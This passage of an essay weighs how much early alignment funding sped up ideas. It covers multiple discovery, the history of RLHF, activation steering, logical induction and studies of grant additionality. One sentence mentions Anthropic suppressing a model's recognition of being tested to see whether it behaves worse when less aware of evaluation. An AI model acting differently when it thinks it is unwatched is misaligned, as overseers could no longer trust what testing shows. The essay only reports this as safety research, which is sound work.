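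The replies show how hard it is to be sure of any example. One reader quoted Einstein as saying that special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905, and proposed general relativity as a better case. Another had suggested the detection of faint radiation left over from the early universe, but others pointed out that a group at Princeton was already preparing to look for it. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek is a stronger example. He kept his method of making microscope lenses secret, and other lensmakers took decades to match them. Because they couldn't simply copy him, we can see from their progress what would have happened without him.

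One participant chose logical induction, a result from MIRI that gives a computer a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. After considering the earlier work, he judged that nobody else had been close to finding it. His opinion sounds expert, but he gave it on a forum friendly to MIRI. A historian of mathematics could check this kind of claim.

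The most useful dispute concerned Gregor Mendel, who worked out basic laws of inheritance by breeding peas, decades before other scientists rediscovered them. One participant put his lead at about 30 years and thought that anyone with basic mathematics could have done the experiments at almost any time in the last few thousand years. By that standard, Mendel was very hard to replace. But another objected that biologists ignored his work until others had found the same laws, so being first made little difference. Someone else had heard that Mendel's data were too tidy and had held genetics back by hiding the exceptions, though nobody in the discussion confirmed this.

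Both sides were right about Mendel because they were measuring different dates. He brought the discovery forward by 30 years but barely changed when people began to use it, and the formula should count only years in which somebody uses the idea. The same could happen in alignment. Suppose a researcher with a small grant publishes a method in 2016, nobody reads the paper, and a company reinvents the method in 2023. The researcher would look far-sighted, and a funder might well cite the grant as a success, even though it hadn't led anyone to use the method sooner.

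Another reply argued that small accelerations can matter. If important discoveries have to come in sequence, making one of them a year early brings all the later ones forward too. Suppose each discovery is worth 6 units a year and a new one follows every year. Moving only one discovery forward by two years adds 12 units once, but moving the whole sequence forward by two years adds 12 units every year for as long as the sequence lasts. This larger benefit requires that the first idea was what held up the rest. If later researchers were also waiting for faster computers, the early idea would have saved them little time.

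### Clues to the missing date

Nobody can observe when others would have reached an idea, but the best clue in the historical record is independent rediscovery, as long as the second group really was independent. John von Neumann worked out Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem himself, but only after learning of the first from Gödel. Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert came closest to general relativity, arguably because they were following Einstein's unfinished work. Without Gödel or Einstein, these apparent replacements may not have been close to the same results.

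*Measure for Measure* points out that even researchers who have never met share a stock of knowledge. This is no problem if that knowledge would have existed anyway. But in a field as small as early alignment research, some of it might have come from the funded group's own drafts, talks and former students. An evaluator should ask what the second group had read and whom they had talked to, even if their paper doesn't cite the funded group.

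Even if nobody rediscovers an idea, someone else might have found it had it not been published. Once a result is public, the people most capable of finding it have little reason to look for it. Others get part of the way and never publish. One participant in Wentworth's discussion drafted a paper in 2016 on how fast alien civilisations might expand, five years before the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues submitted a well-known paper on a similar question. He abandoned the draft because he didn't think the result was significant, and nobody he talked to was interested.

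The time between two versions of an idea is an unreliable measure of how much the first sped things up, because its publication changes what the second group does. Hill and Stein studied teams that had done their experiments but had not yet uploaded a structure when another team beat them to it. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from experiment to upload than teams that were beaten after uploading. They tended to add more structures and more analysis, and some built on the winner's findings. They may also have been slower to begin with, but an evaluator who measured only the gap would probably overstate how far behind they had been. In other cases the second group may hurry, or save time by using the first group's result, and the gap would then understate how far behind it had been.

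Researchers may also misjudge how close their rivals were. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average estimated a 27% chance that a rival would publish first after they had submitted a paper. The actual rate in the data was about 3%. If alignment researchers overestimate competition as much, a historian who interviews them will conclude that too many ideas were about to appear anyway.

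Commercial demand is another reason to expect a replacement. Potter argues that an important problem attracts many people, who draw on the same tools and so reach similar solutions. But strong demand can persist for decades without producing anything that works. Gwern notes in *Timing Technology* that people foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, and that researchers in the 1980s clearly understood how useful a pocket computer would be, long before smartphones took off. Demand may also produce a different version of the idea. A company might pay for interpretability tools that explain a decision to a customer, but not build one that looks for signs of deception.

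A discovery is more likely to have happened anyway if it had only recently become possible. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity soon after physicists became able to cool metals with liquid helium, and others were already asking what happened to electrical resistance at low temperatures. By contrast, René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816, although doctors had listened to the body for millennia and a simple tube would have helped them. When the prerequisites are that old, presumably nobody had thought of the idea. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual reality company Oculus, said that someone could have built his headset in 2007, but that nobody was paying attention.

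In hindsight, people can easily convince themselves that the prerequisites for an idea were all in place. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* describes how they line up the coincidences that led to a surprising result and conclude that the discovery was "in the air". Gwern attributes this partly to survivorship bias. One safeguard would be to show experts the state of a field in a given year, without its later history, and ask them which ideas were about to appear. This would work best with experts from another field, who don't already know the answer.

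Because any of these clues can be wrong, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single date. If the evidence suggests that others would have had the idea one to six years later, the idea worth 6 units a year gets credit for 6 to 36 units. That range is wide, but it rules out zero and the full 60.

### Whether adoption favours replaceable ideas

Mainstream researchers can adopt an idea most easily when they already have the tools to use it and a reason to want it, but under those conditions they might soon have found it themselves. A list of vindicated ideas may therefore contain too many that were likely to have appeared anyway. This is an inference from how adoption seems to work, and none of the studies above tested it on alignment.

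An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a funder backs 100 ideas. Fifty are close to what the mainstream is already doing, and each has a 20% chance of adoption and a lead of one year. The other fifty are remote, and each has a 2% chance of adoption and a lead of 15 years. On average, mainstream researchers adopt ten of the close ideas and one of the remote ones. The average lead of all 100 ideas is eight years, but that of the 11 adopted ones is only 2.3. An evaluator who assumed that the successes were as far ahead of their time as the funder's average idea would give them more than three times the credit they deserve.

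The same example also gives a reason for speculative funding. The one remote success accounts for 15 of the 25 years of acceleration, or 60%. If every year of acceleration is equally valuable, that success did more good than the other ten combined. So even if most of the ideas on a list were about to appear anyway, one that was not could justify much of the spending.

The protein studies partly support the inference, because the most valuable projects had the most competitors. But scientists could see in advance that those proteins were important, whereas vindicated alignment ideas looked unpromising to most researchers at first. Clancy suspects that the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because so few people are trying to make them. This is probably the best reason to expect some heterodox ideas to be hard to replace, but it doesn't help a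 funder tell them apart from the many neglected ideas that never become important.

Adoption also shows only that the mainstream was ready when it adopted the idea, which may be long after the grant. Barbara McClintock argued in the 1940s that some genes move within chromosomes. The Carnegie Institution supported her throughout, though most geneticists dismissed the idea until molecular biologists confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s. She may have brought the idea into use years earlier if her work helped those biologists recognise what they were seeing. Otherwise, her case looks more like Mendel's, and her work did little to speed up the idea's adoption.

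Early researchers can also prepare the mainstream to adopt an idea. They may build the software that others later use, train students who take jobs at large companies, or persuade sceptics that a problem is real. By the time the idea is adopted, it may look like an obvious next step partly because of their work. An evaluator who then called their contribution replaceable would be treating the effects of that work as evidence that the idea would have appeared without it.

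To test the inference properly, someone would have to estimate how many other groups were close to each of a set of funded ideas when the funding began, including ideas that never caught on. If the adopted ideas had more rivals, that would support the inference. Logical induction fits, if the forum participant was right that nobody else was close, because it has not become standard practice in mainstream machine learning. But one case is very little evidence. Until someone does the comparison, it seems reasonable to lower *k* somewhat for ideas that the mainstream adopted quickly and with little persuasion, and to lower it less for ideas that needed much persuasion from the early researchers.

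### If AI systems do more of the research

AI systems that can do research might shorten the lead gained from early funding. This too is an inference, because the historical rates come from human scientists. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone else will reach an idea, and automated research multiplies the number of independent attempts by five. The yearly chance rises to 41%, the average wait falls from ten years to 2.4, and the value added over ten years falls from 39 units to 15.

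The effect is worse for slow projects. If a grant takes three years to produce its idea, the chance that others find the idea before the grant finishes rises from 27% to 79%. A funder who expected ideas funded now to be as many years ahead of other people's work as ideas from 2015 were would then be much too optimistic.

The attempts may not be independent, though, because AI systems that learned from the same papers may try the same approaches. Running five times as many systems would then give much less than five times the chance of finding an idea. Somebody also has to direct them at the problem, and people who ignore an unpopular question may not ask an AI system to work on it either. Automated research should shorten leads most where a computer can quickly score the result, as it can when the goal is to improve a model's performance on a fixed test. It may shorten them much less where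 researchers still disagree about what counts as success, as they do for much of the mathematics of idealised agents.

A shorter lead could also be worth more per year. If developers were about to deploy a dangerous system, getting a working safety method six months earlier might matter more than getting one five years earlier would have in 2015, when there was no such system to use it on. An early idea might also give automated researchers something to build on, so that a small acceleration brings many later results forward. A funder who expects automated research soon therefore has reason to ask whether automated researchers could easily produce each proposed idea themselves, and whether they would need it before they could do anything useful.

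## Three alignment ideas tested against what others were doing

RLHF is the most widely used idea from alignment research, and Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, has publicly argued about what would have happened without it. RLHF can be usefully compared with activation steering, which changes what a language model writes by altering its internal activity as it runs, and with MIRI's logical induction.

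### Human feedback before 2017

Computer scientists were training programs on human judgements years before alignment researchers took this up. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) described a program that learned Tetris from a person who watched it play and signalled approval or disapproval. The program used these signals to build a simple model that predicted how much the trainer would approve of any move, and chose the move with the highest prediction. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines, while the best competing program cleared five at that stage. Programs that learned without a trainer could do far better, but only after hundreds or thousands of games.

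A large part of RLHF is predicting human approval and acting on the prediction. Knox and Stone mainly wanted people with no technical training to be able to teach a machine, though they also noted that the right behaviour for a program may depend on the preferences of the person it serves. Others had already trained a robot dog and a chat-room program on human rewards, but Knox and Stone thought their method was the first to model the trainer's judgement and use that model to choose actions.

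Another part of RLHF is asking people to compare two attempts instead of scoring one. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarms of robots, where an expert often can't write down a reward or demonstrate what each robot should do, but can still tell which of two attempts went better. The program showed the expert an attempt, the expert ranked it against the best one so far, and the program updated its estimate of what the expert wanted before choosing the next attempt. In two simulations, one of a car climbing a hill and one of cancer treatment, about two dozen rankings were enough to produce competent behaviour.

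### What the 2017 paper added

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, combined these ideas with deep learning. The team worked at DeepMind and at OpenAI, which had received a large grant from Open Philanthropy earlier that year. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a program playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned to give each moment a reward such that

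P(contractor prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips. If clip 1 is ahead by 2, for example, the predicted chance is 88%. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the program to earn as much predicted reward as possible, while contractors went on comparing new clips so that the program could not exploit mistakes in the learned reward.

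Christiano and colleagues openly credited earlier work. They listed ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on learning from human ratings or rankings, and wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's. They said their main contribution was scale. Akrour's group had used small problems and hand-chosen features, whereas the 2017 system controlled robots with dozens of joints and played Atari games without such features. It needed human feedback on less than 1% of what it did, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

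The low cost mattered because cost was the usual objection. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most of the machine learning people he spoke with, and many in alignment, doubted that anyone could afford to train a system on human judgements. He was recalling private conversations at least six years later, but the 2017 paper also treats the price of feedback as the main obstacle. RLHF was therefore unorthodox in 2017 but not new, since a few specialists were already pursuing it while most other researchers thought it impractical.

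Three months later another group brought deep learning to the same problem. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) came mainly from the US Army Research Laboratory, though Peter Stone, who had co-written the original Tetris paper, was also on the team. With 15 minutes of live feedback, their program learned to play Atari bowling, often better than the people who had trained it. They cited the June paper and called it similar to their own, so they had read it before they finished. But they would probably have published something close to *Deep TAMER* without it, because three months is a short time to conceive, run and write up such a project, and theirs extended work that Stone had begun nine years earlier.

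In their version, though, the trainer scored the program's behaviour in real time instead of comparing clips, and the program could learn on an ordinary laptop in a few thousand steps, while the OpenAI and DeepMind system took about ten million steps in a simulator. That suits a robot that has to learn in the real world. It would less obviously have led anyone to language models, which produce finished text that people can compare at leisure. But somebody could have taken the idea of comparisons from Akrour's work instead, so the difference in direction may not have lasted long.

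*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places the 2017 paper between these two TAMER systems in its short history and calls many of today's techniques deeply related to the early literature. That seems fair. Even if Christiano's team had never started, researchers would probably have had some deep-learning version of human feedback by the end of 2017.

### The move to language models

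Christiano always meant to use human feedback on language. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype for him on an older type of language model, but the results did not justify a larger version. Christiano had hoped to have a language version by mid-2018, and later judged this schedule about two and a half times too optimistic. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI the year before, started a larger team to work on it.

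In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, using people's choices of the best of four continuations of a text. When the goal was a particular style, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time after 5,000 choices. Summaries took 60,000 choices and came out less well. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, perhaps because the people judging it used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate.

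Ziegler and colleagues also had to stop the model from drifting into strange text that scored well, so they trained it on

R = r − β × log(π ÷ ρ),

where *r* is the predicted human rating of a text, π is the chance that the trained model writes it, and ρ is the chance that the original model would have. If training has made a text 100 times as likely, the penalty is 4.6 × β. Ziegler and colleagues took this penalty from Natasha Jaques and others, who had used it to train models that composed music and held conversations.

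In the same month, a group from Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University published much the same idea in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019). They complained that researchers were training news summarisers to score well on ROUGE, an automatic count of the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE scores barely distinguished good summaries of an article from mediocre ones. Böhm and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on 2,500 summaries that people had already rated for an earlier study, and used its predictions as the reward when training summarisers with reinforcement learning. Five readers gave the resulting summaries an average of 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two leading systems. The group suggested that the same approach could improve translation and dialogue.

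They show no sign of interest in alignment. The German Research Foundation and a German-Israeli programme paid for the work. They do not cite the 2017 paper, although their best reward model learned from pairs of summaries using the same equation. They may have absorbed the idea indirectly from translation papers that they do cite. Even so, a group with a different motive and different funders reached nearly the same result in the same month, which is a clear case of multiple discovery. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged the work as concurrent and listed several other groups that had used human judgements to train systems for translation or conversation.

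The German and Israeli group trained small, specialised summarisers and left the language model inside their reward model unchanged, while OpenAI trained all of a large general model. OpenAI's later assistants developed from that approach. The gap between Christiano's circle and everyone else therefore depends on which step the evaluator is considering.

| Step | Christiano's circle | Closest other group | Gap |
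|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human approval | June 2017 | Knox and Stone, August 2008 | Others nine years earlier |
| Learning from comparisons | June 2017 | Akrour and colleagues, August 2012 | Others five years earlier |
| Deep learning on Atari games | June 2017 | Warnell and colleagues, September 2017 | Three months |
| Summarising text | September 2019 | Böhm and colleagues, September 2019 | None |
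| A general assistant | Early 2022 | DeepMind, September 2022 | Eight months, but not independent |

The general assistant matters most commercially and has the weakest evidence. OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, in early 2022. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, that September, but Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, co-wrote the paper.

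### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT

Christiano published his defence of the work in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that RLHF still mattered little to companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good examples worked almost as well. This baffled Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI.

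Habryka and Christiano first disagreed about whether others would have built RLHF without Christiano's group. In the comments on Christiano's post, Habryka said that no other AI capabilities lab had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. He put that interval at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his point. Christiano replied that RLHF was always going to arrive eventually, and that his group had done it before it was worth much money. He named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done this or something equally good without him. This did not convince Habryka, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams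 that did not trace back to Christiano's.

That is the right test, but ChatGPT is a poor case for it. The people who knew most about RLHF had worked together and then spread out to the few companies with large language models, so by 2022 hardly any independent group was left to observe. Böhm's group was independent, but it had no reason to build a chatbot and probably lacked the means. We can infer from the absence of a rival that companies were not in a hurry, but not how long they would have taken once someone had a reason to try.

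Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether another method could have replaced RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. He attributed its success to the chat format, easy access, and the public not knowing how much language models had improved, which he thought people would have learned anyway when GPT-4 came out. Habryka thought RLHF gave developers finer control, especially over the offensive answers that he believed had ruined earlier chatbots. Christiano thought those chatbots failed because their underlying models were weak.

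Other participants compared two models that OpenAI had sold to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the newer one had gone through reinforcement learning on a reward model, and people who used both disagreed about how much better it was. One regular user noticed a much larger improvement between the original GPT-3 and the 002 model. But OpenAI had trained the 002 model to imitate whichever of its own answers human reviewers rated highest, and one participant counted this as a form of RLHF too. The comparison is therefore some evidence about the last step of the method, but very little about the value of human feedback as a whole.

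Microsoft then released a chatbot for its Bing search engine that became notorious for hostile replies. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Relying on that guess, Habryka treated the release as a natural experiment and concluded that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained the chatbot badly, since it also repeated itself a great deal, which other models without RLHF did not do. Habryka admitted that this was plausible, but offered to bet that more imitation training alone would not fix the problem. A commenter also suggested that RLHF and imitation training produce good answers of similar quality, and differ more in how often they produce terrible ones. If so, both men could be partly right, since a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about its worst answers.

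### Weeks and days

Christiano's and Habryka's estimates were closer than their argument suggests. Christiano at first called the $10 billion totally unreasonable. After Habryka explained that he put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion, which would make ChatGPT's share 2–5%, Christiano said he was probably happy to agree. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards such systems than most AI spending does, so he multiplied its effect by three to five, which gives three to ten weeks. His final estimate was somewhat higher because he also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

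| What the estimate covers | Whose estimate | Time brought forward |
|---|---|---|
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |

All three figures are guesses, and Christiano called the last a wild guess. It covers one man's contribution over four years, so it doesn't contradict Christiano's figure for the release of a product that hundreds of people helped make. "A few days" and Habryka's 8–16 weeks are estimates of different things, so they can't be compared directly.

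To estimate RLHF's effect, an evaluator has to multiply ChatGPT's effect by the share that depended on RLHF. Habryka put that share at half or more, which gives at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano gave no figure, but if imitation would have done nearly as well, the share might be a tenth, and his estimate for RLHF would be one to three days. Their estimates differ by a factor of four to eight for ChatGPT and, on these assumptions, by a factor of 20 to 40 for RLHF. Most of the disagreement is about whether there was a good substitute. A company could largely settle that by training the same model once with RLHF and once with imitation, with equal care and expense, and seeing whether people used the two versions equally.

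### The same discount for benefits and harms

One reader of the post thought Christiano's defence left him with nothing to be proud of. The reader reasoned that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, and if not, it had done harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently still matters, and that in most of science and engineering this is the main effect of anyone's work. He added that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits before anyone can call the net effect negative.

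The earlier formula for the value of an acceleration makes the point clearer once it includes harm:

net effect = years of acceleration × (benefit per year − harm per year) + lasting difference in direction.

Suppose that RLHF brings 10 units of benefit and 4 of harm a year. If the early work brought it forward by two years, the net benefit is 12 units, and if by one month, half a unit. If the harm were 14 units a year, the net losses would be 8 units and a third of a unit. The early work therefore had a smaller effect if the idea was about to appear anyway, but whether that effect was good or bad doesn't change. A critic who says that RLHF started a race between companies can't also say that the early work made no difference.

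One can legitimately avoid this problem by arguing that, without the early work on RLHF, the benefits would have been delayed longer than the harms. Companies would have made chatbots pleasant to use as soon as there was money in it, so perhaps the early work brought the harm forward by only a month. No company had the same reason to use RLHF in 2019 as a first step towards harder alignment problems, so perhaps it brought that benefit forward by years. This is roughly Christiano's position. He wanted RLHF early so that researchers could start on what came next, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge or break a hard question into parts that a person can check.

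But Christiano also gave the best argument against this, which is that most of that further research didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3 and seems to have started working only on later ones. He had expected interesting results from one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods that suited small models. If he is right, the lack of larger models was holding the research up, and having RLHF early saved less time than he had hoped.

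He also thinks that if companies had been slower to make models useful, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would then have caught up more suddenly and dangerously. This later catching up would reduce the harm that early RLHF did by speeding up progress, but it would also reduce any benefit of having useful AI sooner.

The lasting effect on companies' direction is the hardest part to judge. Christiano thought it good to push them towards a clean method whose goal they could adjust, instead of a collection of tricks. Some of his readers thought he had pushed them the wrong way, because a model that only predicts text seemed safer to them than one that tries to earn a reward. He replied that nobody could have kept companies from applying reinforcement learning to language models, and that his talks with people at OpenAI before he began had convinced him of this. His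 reply fits slightly awkwardly with his recollection that most researchers thought human feedback impractical, but people can reject a method while it is expensive and adopt it once it becomes cheap.

### Activation steering

When a language model reads or writes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. To steer a model, a researcher records the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one from the other. The researcher then adds the difference back in while the model is writing:

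new activations = old activations + *c* × (activations for "Love" − activations for "Hate"),

where *c* sets the strength. The model then tends to write more affectionately, though nobody has retrained it or changed the visible prompt.

Alexander Turner and colleagues described this version in a forum post in May 2023 and in a paper that August, *Activation Addition*. They belonged to the alignment community, which relied heavily on private donors, and had come to the method through experiments on a small network that solved mazes. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, published by Subramani, Suresh and Peters in May 2022, had already added such vectors to a model's activations, though Turner's work looked like an original success within the alignment community. The three had also used simple subtraction to turn negative reviews into positive ones. Two of them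 worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up for general AI research. In 2019, a team led from Uber had altered a model's activations as it wrote to control its topic and tone.

Turner's group cited the 2022 paper and claimed a narrower advance. Subramani's team had found each vector by slow trial and adjustment, while Turner's group only had to subtract the model's activations on one prompt from those on another. Less than four weeks after the forum post, Li and colleagues at Harvard published *Inference-Time Intervention*, which described shifting a model's activations to make its answers more truthful. They cited both groups, but they could hardly have planned and finished the work in that time. In October 2023 a large team led from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded, brought many such methods together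 in *Representation Engineering*.

Alignment donors funded part of this research, and other people did closely related work before and at the same time. Without Turner's group, researchers would probably have had a usable form of steering within months. His version may have spread faster because it was easy to try, which would be a real but small contribution.

Researchers have taken up steering widely, but it has not become a standard way to build products. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model changed its behaviour more reliably than any steering method they tested. Steering is more useful when a prompt would defeat the purpose. In September 2025 Anthropic reported suppressing activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, to see whether the model behaved worse when less aware of being tested. This use is close to what alignment researchers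 wanted from the method. At the start of 2026, steering was a common tool for studying and testing models, but it was far less established in that role than RLHF is in training them.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. A computer that has not yet calculated a very distant digit of π doesn't meet that standard. The digit is already fixed, but until the computer calculates it, a sensible estimate is a 10% chance that it is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a general account of such reasoning in *Logical Induction* (2016).

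Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true and its price serves as its probability. The traders are computer programs that have to decide within a reasonable time. The prices count as good reasoning if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another, a trader could get rich by selling every time, so a good market has to settle near 10 cents. They proved that a program can produce such prices, though far too slowly for anyone to use, and that many other desirable properties follow.

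The evidence suggests that others would have taken a long time to find this result. Philosophers had connected probability with betting since the 1920s, and logicians had been assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences since the 1960s, but nobody had combined these ideas in this way. Marcus Hutter and colleagues published a different approach to the problem in 2013. Others who had worked on it recently, including Christiano and Abram Demski, had ties to MIRI, so their work is poor evidence of what would have happened without MIRI. Very few people were looking for such a result, which suggests a long wait but also makes it impossible to say whether it would have been ten years or fifty.

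Mainstream machine learning researchers have made little use of the idea, though apparently not because of its quality. When Open Philanthropy renewed MIRI's funding in 2017, it cited a very positive review of the paper by a leading machine learning researcher. The paper has mostly influenced theorists. For example, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer built on it in 2023 in a theory of how an agent with limited computing power should make choices.

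As with Mendel's laws, the lead counts only for years in which somebody uses the idea. If machine learning researchers never use it, the lead has no value in their field, though it may still have helped alignment theorists.

### Adoption against lead

| | Use in mainstream machine learning | Probable lead over others |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Standard in training assistants | Months at most for the method, unknown for assistants |
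| Activation steering | Common in research, occasional in testing | Months |
| Logical induction | Very little | Many years |

The order fits the suspicion that mainstream researchers most readily adopt ideas they were about to find themselves. Three cases are far too few to establish this, especially since RLHF was chosen because it succeeded and logical induction because it makes a good contrast. A simpler explanation is that RLHF and steering work on models that companies already have, while logical induction is mathematics with no practical program attached. That difference alone could account for how many rivals each idea had and how much it was used.

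A funder would most like an idea that is widely used and has a long lead over other groups' work, but none of the three clearly meets both conditions. RLHF comes closest if Habryka was right that no independent group was about to build it into an assistant, though he sees that lead as the main reason to regret RLHF.

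## Whether the grant changed what was done

An idea can be hard to replace even when its funder is easy to replace. A donor who gave MIRI a tenth of its budget in 2015, for example, may have had no effect on logical induction, if someone else would have made up the difference. An evaluator can write a grant's additionality as a fraction of the work it paid for:

additionality = (work with the grant − work without it) ÷ work with the grant.

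Suppose a grant pays for twelve months of research. The table lists what could happen without the grant, with an invented probability for each possibility.

| Without the grant | Work that still happens | Additionality | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another funder pays | 12 months | 0% | 40% |
| The researcher works unpaid in spare time | 3 months | 75% | 10% |
| The project shrinks | 6 months | 50% | 20% |
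| The project starts a year late | 12 months | 0%, but a year's delay | 10% |
| Nobody does the work | None | 100% | 20% |

The expected additionality is 37.5%, with a further 10% chance that the grant saved a year. The share of an idea's value that is due to the grant, *k*, is the expected additionality multiplied by the share that others would not have produced. In the earlier example of an idea with a two-year lead, the share that others would not have produced was a fifth, so *k* is about 0.2 × 0.375, or 0.075. A funder who claimed the whole value would overstate the grant's effect by a factor of about 13.

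Some of these alternatives are easy to find. Abram Demski went back to his research in 2024 before he had found new funding. When the blogger Scott Alexander ran a grants programme, the Long-Term Future Fund offered to pay for every good AI proposal he received, and another donor offered to fund the ones it didn't want, according to a post reproduced in *Long Term Future Fund*. The Good Science Project reports that biomedical laboratories with several grants move money around when one lapses for 30 days or more before its renewal, but where the lapsed grant was the only one, students and junior researchers are more likely to end up without a job.

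If another funder would have paid for a project anyway, a grant to it isn't necessarily wasted, because that funder can spend the money on something else. The grant then in effect pays for whatever that funder chooses next, which may be better or worse than the original project. Alexander took other funders into account, reasoning that if an AI proposal and a global poverty proposal were equally valuable, he should fund the poverty one and pass the AI one to the Long-Term Future Fund.

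### Applicants on either side of the line

Comparing everyone who won a grant with everyone who didn't would exaggerate what the money did, because reviewers try to pick the better applicants. A fairer comparison uses only the applicants just above and just below the funding line. If reviewers can't reliably tell the 20th-best application from the 21st, the choice between them is close to random, so a later difference between applicants near the line is probably an effect of the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works best when the funder strictly follows the ranking, and it estimates the effect only for borderline applicants.

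*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied all applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. NIH mostly followed its reviewers' scores but sometimes funded applications out of order, so the chance of funding changed sharply near the funding cutoff without going from zero to certain. Jacob and Lefgren used this change to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the applicant. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, a 7% increase. This implies that a comparable scientist without the grant published about 14 papers in that time.

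Jacob and Lefgren suggest that scientists who lose an NIH grant move to another source of money, so this result need not mean that $1.7 million buys only one paper. If so, the research may have depended heavily on having some funder but very little on that funder being the NIH.

The finding has an awkward implication for alignment, which now has many more funders. Suppose three other funders each had a 30% chance of paying for a project. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one would have paid is 66%. If all three rely on the same advisers, it could be as low as 30%. A proposal that most advisers dislike might have only a 5% chance with each funder, or 14% with at least one if they decide independently. Defenders of heterodox funding can fairly cite this as a reason to expect higher additionality from unpopular agendas. But their argument depends on how many funders would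 say no, and the success of earlier agendas has no bearing on that.

Other studies disagree about how much grants matter. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) examined the teams behind 1,263 proposals that had reached the second round of New Zealand's Marsden Fund, using the reviewers' evaluations to allow for differences in quality. According to Te Pūnaha Matatini, a New Zealand research centre, the study found that winning a grant increased a team's papers and citations. This may be because New Zealand scientists have fewer other places to apply, but that is a guess.

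Counting only the lead scientist's papers may also miss part of the effect. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (2022) followed whole laboratories and found that more money brought more papers, with little effect on their quality. The largest increase was in papers not directly related to the grant, and the lead scientist was often not an author, according to Ohio State University's *federal research funding has positive ripple effects*.

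New Zealand has also tried a real experiment. From 2013 its Health Research Council awarded some grants by lottery, in a scheme for unconventional ideas that might transform a field. Reviewers first removed the unsuitable proposals, and the council then drew lots among the rest. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 of these applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39. That range runs from a loss of a third to a gain of 39%, and includes the 7% gain at NIH. On the website of HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, the researchers describe the result as inconclusive and the study as a proof of concept. Of these studies, it is the most relevant to heterodox funding, but it was too small to show whether winning a grant changed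 how much researchers published.

These counts of papers don't show whether the money changed the subject of the research. Someone who fails to get a grant for an odd idea may get one for a conventional idea and publish just as much. The count would then show no effect from losing the first grant, even though the researcher had dropped the odd idea. Azoulay and colleagues looked at changes of topic in the Howard Hughes study, but they compared two kinds of funding, so their results can't show what the scientists would have done with no funding. For a heterodox agenda, whether people keep working on the proposed problem matters more than how much they publish.

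### How an early grant leads to later ones

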